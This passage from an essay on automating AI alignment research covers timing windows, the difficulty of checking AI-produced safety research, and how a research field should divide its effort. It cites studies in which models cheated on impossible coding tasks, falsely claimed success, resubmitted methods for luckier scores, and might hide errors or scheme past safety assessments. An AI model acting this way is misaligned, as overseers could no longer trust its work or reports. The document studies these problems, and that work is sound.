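A much longer delay would weaken the case for preparing now. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Kokotajlo's team for roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. An unready field that needed two years to prepare could still use 80% of a ten-year window. But Carlsmith worries that long global pauses will be hard to achieve. He thinks if people can hold back capabilities only a little, the outcome depends heavily on whether they can safely automate alignment research. He also warns that doing a great deal of such research during very rapid AI progress would be extremely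 dangerous, so extra time would still be valuable.

If there were a clear warning that the transition was about to begin, Cotra would like it to take 10 or 20 years instead of one. She prefers slow progress to a stop, because capabilities might jump when the stop ended. Companies could put anything from none to nearly all of their AI labour into building more capable AI. They could also improve the AI skills that help with defence, as long as the systems remained controllable.

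This kind of slowdown works only if somebody can use the AI labour it frees. Suppose a company cuts the share of its AI labour spent on capabilities from 95% to 50%, but its safety team has enough projects and staff to use only 10%. The other 40% would do nothing for safety, and the company would soon be tempted to move it back to capabilities.

Whether a pause lengthens the window also depends on its timing and terms. If developers stop before AI can do much alignment research, the window both opens and closes later. That gives people more time for their own research and for preparation, but it doesn't lengthen the window. If developers stop later but also forbid staff from using the most capable models, automated research with those models stops too. To lengthen the window, developers have to hold AI at a level where it is useful and still safe, and let safety teams keep using it.

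Preparation can also make a pause easier to justify. Carlsmith notes that automated alignment research can produce evidence of danger even when it can't solve the underlying problem. In the AI2040 roadmap, decisions about when to pause and when to hand work over to AI depend strongly on the state of the safety work. A company with well-tested evaluations would be more likely to persuade competitors and governments to slow down.

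Those evaluations might also show that the available systems are misaligned and that nobody can get useful safety research out of them. Cotra hopes such a finding would become widely known and lead to a slowdown, but people would then have to do the research without AI's help. A longer slowdown would give them more time for the work the hedging argument recommends.

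## Whether checking AI-produced alignment research is the bottleneck

An alignment field that was ready when an automation window opened could have thousands of new studies within weeks, but they would help only if people could tell which ones to believe. If today's ways of checking research are good enough, or if automated researchers can quickly improve them, work on better checks can wait until the window opens. Otherwise people need to build them beforehand.

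### How a safety assessment can survive review and still be wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the most detailed argument for expecting trouble. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. People first confirm that one generation isn't scheming. Those agents and human researchers then work on aligning a more capable generation and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new generation is scheming. If the probability is low enough, the developer puts the new agents to work, and they help to assess the generation after them. People hand over a larger share of the research each time.

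Agents could deliberately sabotage this research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if none of them do.

The argument starts from the tasks that alignment research involves. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, such as whether a proof is valid. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people may still judge them well. For example, almost everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, though nobody can write down exactly what makes the picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Asking more people to check the answer may not help, because they may all make the same mistake.

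A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. The first is judging how far a good result carries over to situations researchers haven't tested. They can't release a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as its honesty in staged conversations. The second is combining many uncertain results into a single probability.

Scientists have often made bad judgements like these. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium, until later experiments and a better theory corrected them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, such correction works well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous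 model.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some later arguments may use concepts that people can't understand. Reviewers may also have to hurry because there is so much to read.

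Another difficulty is that developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80, and that further training removes 72 of those 80. Reviewers now find only eight errors and reasonably conclude that the work has improved, which makes them less likely to suspect the 20 errors they still miss. The problem would be worse if training also taught agents to make new errors that are harder to spot, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible.

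Models already misreport their work, though people can usually catch this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

The danger grows as agents take over more of the judgement. In the early stages, people would set the research directions and assemble the safety assessment. Even then, an agent testing a model for bad behaviour would have to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. Later, agents might invent the metrics that other agents try to score well on. A flaw in one of those metrics would affect every study that used it.

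### Ten papers that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine several papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose that before reading the papers, we think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming and a 90% chance that the theory behind the tests is right. A model that isn't scheming passes the test in every paper. If the theory is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the theory is wrong, the tests can't detect scheming, so a scheming model passes all of them.

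An assessor who treats the papers as independent calculates that a scheming model has a 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55% chance of passing each test, and so a 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the assessor puts the probability of scheming at about 0.25%.

But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the true chance that a scheming model passes every test is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10.1%. After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%. The assessor's estimate is too low by a factor of about 36, even though the assessor allowed for the right amount of doubt about each paper.

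The same assumptions can be used to compare ways of adding evidence:

| Evidence, with every test passed | Estimate if papers are treated as independent | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten papers | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 papers that depend on the same theory | Almost zero | 9.1% |
| Ten papers, plus one that doesn't depend on the theory | 0.13% | 4.8% |
| Ten papers, plus work that raises confidence in the theory to 99% | 0.11% | 1.1% |

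Ninety more papers that depend on the theory barely change the correct estimate, but one that doesn't nearly halves it. Automated researchers could easily produce those ninety papers, and an assessor who didn't notice that they all relied on the same theory would become almost certain that the model was safe.

In practice, nobody would have a complete list of what the papers share. Agents with the same weights and training tend to have the same blind spots, and human reviewers share biases too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study of ten failures described earlier, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% of the methods belonged to a different single family. The agents were following the dominant literature, as people also do, and on two other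 failures they changed approach when something else worked better. Still, a hundred automated researchers may provide much less variety than one would expect from so many.

An assessor could ask an agent to choose a few key papers, which would have simpler connections to one another, but the assessor would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues think it may help to use techniques from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

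### Judging a piece of research by how it was made

People often rely on work they can't check line by line. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its arguments, or look into its authors' reputations and the peer review behind it. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation.

Most real judgements of work combine inspecting it with evidence about whoever produced it. An employer may be good at finding accidental bugs in a programmer's code but bad at finding bugs the programmer has hidden. Good evidence that the programmer is honest therefore makes the employer's inspection more reliable. Researchers usually have such evidence about their colleagues but much less of it about AI systems, so they may need to inspect an AI system's research more closely than a colleague's, even if both are equally good.

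AI can help people check AI-produced alignment research. In scalable oversight, for example, AI systems might divide a hard question into easier ones or argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith isn't sure how far this can go. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory research, however well the task was divided. But he is interested in automated researchers at the level of top human experts, whose work should be much easier to check than a superintelligence's.

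Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in these methods. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant one experiment is to a different model. The methods also lack a good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are connected, as with the ten papers. Dividing up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established whether this is true of alignment research.

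Evaluating the process means learning how an AI system behaves on tasks that people can't mark. Carlsmith suggests training a system on physics problems of difficulty level one and testing it on level two, which people can still mark. Good results would be some evidence that it would do well at level three, which people can't mark. Researchers could also examine a model's internal workings for evidence of whether it is trying to do good research.

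Bowkis and colleagues agree that this could work if people understood how training on one task affects performance on another. But suppose researchers train an agent to predict the results of honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests. To find out, the researchers would have to judge its designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

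### Why empirical research is easier to check

Carlsmith orders research by how well people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a score improves | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether auditors can discover a model's hidden objective |
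| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Devising an overall strategy for safety |

Much alignment research belongs in the middle row, where Carlsmith thinks people have a good record. He also thinks alignment researchers have some advantages over other scientists. They can observe a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and they can run experiments at computer speed, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

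Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, since anyone who wants AI to cure cancer or design products has to tell good work from bad. Their methods may transfer to alignment, but Carlsmith warns that they could come too late, because AI companies might automate capabilities research first and leave biology until their systems are already dangerous. Mistakes in other fields also usually do less harm. A company that trusts a flawed safety case may not be able to try again, as it could after a failed training run.

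Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the top alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that they can't test. Bowkis and colleagues don't dispute that AI can run useful experiments, but they worry about the final judgement of whether a model is safe. Carlsmith accepts that this judgement is partly conceptual. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the experiments can improve that judgement.

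### When the decisive test is too dangerous to run

Some conclusions about alignment may be impossible to check safely, however much effort goes into it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note for colleagues at AISI, compares this with testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients provides the most direct evidence but could kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does in a person.

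Capabilities research has useful tests between these extremes. A developer could train an AI system to make money in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and then by running a company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the developer could usually try again after a failure. The resulting system might still be dangerous, though the test itself would be fairly safe.

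The most direct test of alignment research is to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may reward work that is merely persuasive. The note suggests that alignment may have no tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If that remains true as AI improves, AI could eventually automate capabilities research but not alignment research, even if the alignment problem has a solution.

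How serious this is depends partly on how much each new model differs from the last. One commenter on the AISI note was encouraged that AI has improved fairly continuously, with smaller gaps between releases. If developers move in small steps, they can check predictions about one model before they build the next, while mistakes are still survivable. But a small improvement in ability can give a model a new opportunity to do harm that no earlier test would have covered. A long automation window would leave more time for these intermediate checks than a short one.

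### Experiments on tasks with a score

AI agents have done very well on alignment problems for which people had already chosen a measure of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), for example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability.

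According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached a score of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains from Claude's method vanished in production. A nearly perfect score on two small models was therefore poor evidence of how the method would perform on the models Anthropic sells. This failure was easy to discover because the researchers could try the method on another model. They wouldn't have that option if the method were meant to keep a superintelligence under control.

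The August 2026 study of ten alignment failures had more safeguards against misleading scores. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks, and the score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret from them. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a separate AI monitor checked the paper against the code.

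On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on the secret benchmark. The selected methods helped in almost every case in a different kind of test, where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over. Having several independent measures therefore seems to matter, and people need to build them before the agents start.

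To compare the agents with human researchers, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison needs some care because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably did well by luck, while the people had no chance to see their results and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check for lost abilities.

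*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* therefore treats the result as evidence for a division of work in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human participant. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their scores, which counts against the view that human direction always multiplies AI output. But the benchmarks already incorporated a lot of human direction.

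The researchers also tried something close to the plan that AISI describes. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten known failures. Nobody tested whether it could find an unknown failure or decide whether the new model was safe to use.

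The researchers excluded 39 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. That is encouraging, but the study can't show how much cheating the researchers missed.

### Experiments on open-ended questions

AI agents have been much less successful when they have to decide what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was designed for.

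An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents also began with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but rejected them after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting claims. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

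The agents could ask another AI system to review their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

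For questions like these, producing good research is currently a bigger obstacle than recognising bad research. That could change once agents write papers good enough to convince a specialist. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer could distinguish good work from bad or would have rejected any paper. The study therefore didn't test AISI's main worry, research that looks right to experts but is wrong.

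The study also covered only two questions, and the graders, who had already chosen their own approaches, knew that AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A further run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set-up, produced similar failures, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model.

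This kind of grading would be hard to repeat on a large scale. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and a careful review takes days. If each review took two days, 1,000 papers would occupy about eight experts for a year. Ordinary peer review is quicker but unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

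### What happens to human review when output grows

Software companies are already producing code faster than people can review it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

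The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

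The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the company's code slipped only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues warn that these are weak measures. A steady merge rate means little when the review that decides what to merge has become more lenient or automated. Neither measure covers undiscovered defects, failures in use, or code that will be hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

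A similar pattern has appeared in open-source AI software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The median rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The decline may therefore come mainly from a few very productive people, the kind a laboratory running automated alignment research would employ.

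Neither study measured alignment research, and a bad software change is easier to reverse than a decision to deploy a dangerous model. But both studies show that an organisation can lose much of its human review without an obvious change in the metrics it tracks. An alignment team under pressure to use a short automation window could lose its review in the same way.

### Checks that people could build now

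To test a method of checking research, people need problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so an expert's answer shows whether the method has helped non-experts. The other is research finished so recently that the results can't be in the AI system's training data.

They propose nine projects. The last column is a rough judgement of which could start with today's models:

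| Project | What researchers would do | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue finished research | Give agents the notes and code from a completed project and compare their next steps with what people did | Yes, where teams have kept records |
| Forecast connected events | Test whether agents can combine evidence that isn't independent | Yes |
| Compare teams | Have non-experts use agents to solve problems with known answers, under different review methods | Yes |
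| Simulate generalisation | Train models on easily marked tasks and see which training helps with finished research problems | Yes, with older models that haven't seen the answers |
| Explain generalisation | Use theory and models' internal workings to predict how training carries over to new tasks | Yes, but it could take years |
| Condense a body of research | Have an agent produce a few new studies from which another agent can predict the original findings | On a small scale |
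| Design new oversight methods | Find ways to recombine judgements whose uncertainties are connected | Yes, though stronger agents may expose new problems |
| Help people judge | Test which aids let non-experts evaluate work that normally needs an expert | Yes |
| Hide errors | Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team looks for them | Yes, and again for each new model |

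Most of this work doesn't need an automated researcher, so there is little reason to wait for a window to open. The projects with human participants would be especially hard to rush, because faster AI doesn't make people read or learn faster. Carlsmith proposes similar experiments, such as planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether people can find them with AI help. He expects automated researchers to run a great many of these experiments, but people would need some results beforehand to know how far to trust their first batch.

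The project on hidden errors could also show how much AI-produced research a laboratory can responsibly use. Planted errors may be easier to find than agents' accidental ones, so the results would probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Even so, if reviewers found 95% of the errors in a set of ten papers but only 40% in a set of a thousand, the laboratory would know to limit how much research it accepted until its checks improved.

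## How a community should divide its effort, and why one person's answer differs

Work on most of the checks for AI-produced research could start with today's models, but the people who do it have less time to prepare for a world without an automation window. One researcher can reasonably choose whichever work looks most valuable. If everyone in the field chooses this way, the field may achieve less than it did before anyone considered how to divide the work.

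### The value of the next unit

This can happen because work on a problem usually has diminishing returns. The first engineers on a monitoring pipeline build the most important parts, and the fiftieth works on the remaining details.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 units of effort to divide between no-window work and window preparation. The probability of no window is 0.4 and the probability of a long one is 0.6. No-window work has a leverage of 3 if no window opens, window preparation has a leverage of 1 if one does, and neither helps in the other world. On each side the benefit grows with the square root of effort, so people need four times the effort to achieve twice as much. If *x* units go to no-window work, the expected benefit is

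0.4 × 3 × √*x* + 0.6 × 1 × √(100 − *x*) = 1.2√*x* + 0.6√(100 − *x*)

The best split puts 80 units into no-window work and 20 into window preparation, for a value of 13.4. Putting all 100 units into no-window work has a value of 12.0, about 11% less.

The field can find the best split by comparing how much one more unit of effort would add on each side. Moving effort to the side where it adds more raises the total until the two gains are equal, which happens with 80% on no-window work and 20% on window preparation. At 95 to 5, the next unit adds 2.2 times as much in window preparation as in no-window work.

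One person is too small a part of the field to change these values much, so they can put all their time into whichever side gains more from it. If 60% of the field's effort goes to no-window work and 40% to window preparation, no-window work gains more, by a factor of about 1.6. If the split is 95 to 5, window preparation gains more. Two people with the same beliefs about AI should therefore choose opposite sides if one joins at the first split and the other at the second. The hedging argument leaves out how the field is divided, so no one can use it to work out which case they are in.

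When the field splits its effort 60 to 40 between worlds without an automation window and worlds with one, its work is worth 13.1. Each person preparing for a window would do more good by switching, provided the others stay where they are. If they all switch, the split becomes 100 to 0 and the total falls to 12.0.

People who suspect that others are reasoning the same way can correct for it. Here, only half of those preparing for a window should move, so each could toss a coin to decide. They could also move one at a time, checking the division before each move, and stop at about 80 to 20. Both methods work without anyone in charge, though the second needs up-to-date information about what everyone is doing.

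The example still supports a large tilt toward no-window work, whose higher leverage raises its share from 31 units to 80. Most of the loss from a full tilt comes from giving up the last few units of preparation, and moving just five units back to preparation recovers nearly three quarters of that loss. Any split that gives no-window work between 60 and 95 units comes within 3% of the best result, so a field with these returns can do well without knowing the exact numbers.

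### How the best split changes with the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Best split (no-window work / preparation) | Loss from a full tilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 20 | 11% |
| The probability of no window is 0.2 | 36 / 64 | 40% |
| Most preparation can wait, so its leverage is 0.3 | 98 / 2 | 1% |
| Returns diminish faster (fourth root of effort) | 72 / 28 | 22% |
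| Returns are constant on both sides | 100 / 0 | None |
| Preparation is worthless below 40 units | 60 / 40 | 8% |
| Preparation is worthless below 70 units | 100 / 0 | None |

If most preparation can wait, the field should put only about 2% of its effort into it and would lose very little by dropping it. However, this assumes that all preparation is alike. If software can wait but agreements with companies can't, the agreements still have a leverage near 1 and the software has almost none, so the field should drop most of the software work and keep working on the agreements.

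With constant returns, the hundredth unit of effort achieves as much as the first. A unit is always worth 1.2 in no-window work and 0.6 in preparation, so the community should put all its effort into no-window work. The best choice for one person is then also the best rule for everyone.

A threshold changes the answer more abruptly. Suppose preparation achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size and follows the usual curve after that. A threshold of 20 units or less makes no difference, because the field would put 20 into preparation anyway. If the threshold is between 20 and 64 units, the field should put exactly that amount into preparation. At 64, this split is worth 1.2 × √36 + 0.6 × √64, or 12.0, the same as a full tilt. Above 64, the field should drop preparation altogether. The worst choice is to stop just short of the threshold. If preparation needs 40 units and gets 35, the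 total is only 9.7.

The calculation leaves out short windows and work that helps in both worlds, such as control evaluations. Such work deserves more effort than either side's figures suggest. The square-root curve also favours spreading effort, because it makes the first small amount of any work extremely valuable. Putting all effort into one side can never be best on that curve, so the answer depends heavily on whether the curve is realistic.

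### Whether alignment researchers add up

The alignment researcher Nate Soares has argued that people in his field don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He says a new researcher with the vision to lead usually sets off in a new direction rather than speeding up someone else's. He guesses that assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such leader about twice as fast. He has tried and failed to get several leaders to work in one direction, though he accepts that others might succeed.

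Soares illustrates the worry with a toy model in which every leader's approach would eventually work but takes 30 years. The field then finishes 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. In reality some approaches are shorter than others, so he expects extra people to reduce the wait at least a little. His evidence is his own experience with a small number of researchers. One commenter agreed, adding that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature and that they knew of none that had matured faster.

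If Soares is right, returns diminish very quickly within one approach, because its leader soon has all the help they can use. Adding new approaches could have quite different returns. If each new approach has an independent 1% chance of succeeding before dangerous AI arrives, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with ten approaches and 63% with 100. The hundredth adds less than 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the first. But if each approach has only a 0.1% chance, the hundredth adds about 90% as much as the first. Someone who thinks every approach is very unlikely to succeed therefore has some reason to treat no-window research as having nearly constant returns, which favours concentrating on it.

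That applies only to people who can start a new approach, and Soares considers them rare. Most newcomers would join an existing one. His claim also weakens the hedging argument because, if good approaches take decades, adding people can't do much about a no-window world that arrives in three years. The leverage of 3 in the example would then be too high.

Preparing for an automation window involves different kinds of work. Engineers writing monitoring software can probably divide the work in the usual way until the software is good enough. An agreement about a company's computing power has a clear threshold, because it is worth nothing until the company accepts it.

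Suppose no-window work has constant returns, scaled so that 100 units are still worth 12, while preparation keeps its square-root returns. Even then, the best split is about 94 units for no-window work and 6 for preparation, and putting all 100 into no-window work loses 6% of the value of that split. Dropping preparation is justified only if it takes more than 25 units to be of any use.

### Kitcher's chemists

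Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in other fields. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it, and the group fails because only guesswork would have worked.

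In Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people *n* who use it. One version of this chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the highest chance the method can reach and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as *n* grows. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. That assumption suits automation windows, because a no-window world and a long-window world also exclude each other.

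If *N* people are available, the number who should use the better method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and the chance of success is at most 60% with crystallography and 30% with the other method. If everyone chooses crystallography, the group has a 60% chance of success. If about 53 choose crystallography and 47 choose the other method, the group has an 89% chance. Dividing the work makes most sense when there are many people, when extra effort quickly improves a method's chance of success, or when the methods are about equally promising.

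Kitcher considers the reply that believing a theory is different from working on it. In alignment, a researcher could believe that no-window worlds matter most and still choose to prepare for a window. But Kitcher points out that this choice makes sense only if people consider what their colleagues are doing and care about what the whole group achieves. His example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when it seemed to face overwhelming objections. Du Toit's choice may have been unreasonable given the evidence at the time, but it benefited geology.

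Less noble motives can have the same effect. Suppose whoever discovers the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. As crystallography gets crowded, each person's chance of winning falls, so some switch to guesswork. With the numbers above, they settle at 68 to 32, which gives the group a success rate of 88.7%, close to the best possible 89.4%.

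In Kitcher's other version, a method's chance of success rises slowly until enough people are working on it, as with the thresholds above. A group that starts with everyone on one method can then get stuck there. Suppose guesswork needs 30 people to reach its full 30% chance, and all 100 chemists are using crystallography. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switched to guesswork alone would have only a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. But if eight switch together, each has a slightly better chance than before. Kitcher therefore thinks science can benefit if laboratory heads are able to move several people at once.

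One researcher preparing alone for an automation window can't negotiate access to a company's models, build the tools and learn to direct a thousand agents, but eight people might make a useful start.

The prize is harder to apply to alignment, because nobody may ever know that a safeguard prevented a catastrophe, and if the safeguards fail, there may be no one left to award prizes. Alignment researchers do get jobs, grants and reputations, but these depend on what their colleagues already value. A field that has accepted the hedging argument would probably give little credit for window preparation, so ambitious researchers would have another reason to avoid it.

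### How credit for discoveries directs effort

Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule is especially good at dividing effort among research programmes. As Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists compare a programme's chance of success with the credit they could expect from it. More of them join the promising programmes, but some choose less promising ones because there is less competition.

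Strevens also describes a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards people according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. It resembles the rule in the 100-unit example, where each person goes wherever the next unit adds most. He prefers the priority rule because it draws more people to the project with the best prospects.

Such a rule may not serve alignment well, for several reasons. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence assumes scientists' findings will replicate. If only the first person to report a result gets credit, few people have a reason to check it. A field about to receive thousands of AI-produced studies would need many people to check them.

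Rubin and Schneider add that credit spreads from person to person and may never reach the one who earned it. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider argue that unequal connections among scientists can disadvantage people from marginalised groups and move the division of labour away from the optimum. Someone outside the best-known organisations who prepares for an automation window could lose credit in the same way.

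Individual ambition can also draw too many people to one subject. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out that a problem worth pursuing alone may not be worth pursuing when several strong teams are racing to solve it, and that there is no reason to assume strategic scientists will divide themselves in the way best for society. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself later examined how the priority rule could fail through herding, in which far too many researchers join one programme.

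### What people know about each other's work

The calculations so far assume that people know how the field is divided. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens when they don't. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. The scientists were placed on a map where distance represented how easily they could communicate, and each could see only the choices of those within a certain radius.

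When everyone could see everyone else, the scientists divided themselves well, and most worked on the harder project. When they could see no further than 12 units, about half the distance needed to see the whole map, a majority chose the easier project. When they could see less than seven units, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues on the easy project overestimates how much difference one more person will make there.

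Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were. Even though the scientists' errors averaged zero, up to 7% of them ended up on the wrong project, or nearly 12% when the easier project was made even easier. They usually crowded the easier project, although a group of only 50 crowded the harder one. When the scientists both disagreed and had a limited view, some of the errors cancelled out.

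We can't use a simulated map to estimate how many alignment researchers are in the wrong job, but the mechanism is plausible. No-window research often has established methods, journals and supervisors, so it is probably easier to join than most window preparation. Researchers who can't see how many others have joined it may join it too.

Muldoon and Weisberg thought scientists could not use the colleagues they know to estimate how a whole field divides its effort, because people mostly know others who do similar work and have no good way to tell how large the field is. Published counts of the alignment field help with judging its size, but alignment researchers still mostly know others who do similar work, and AI companies keep much of their research private.

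### How shared evidence can end a line of work too soon

A field can also crowd into one option because everyone learns too quickly from the same results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. At first, they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it.

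If all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them still favors the new treatment, so nobody tries it again, and further work on the familiar treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about the other trial, their probability would still have been about 0.56, and they would have run another trial.

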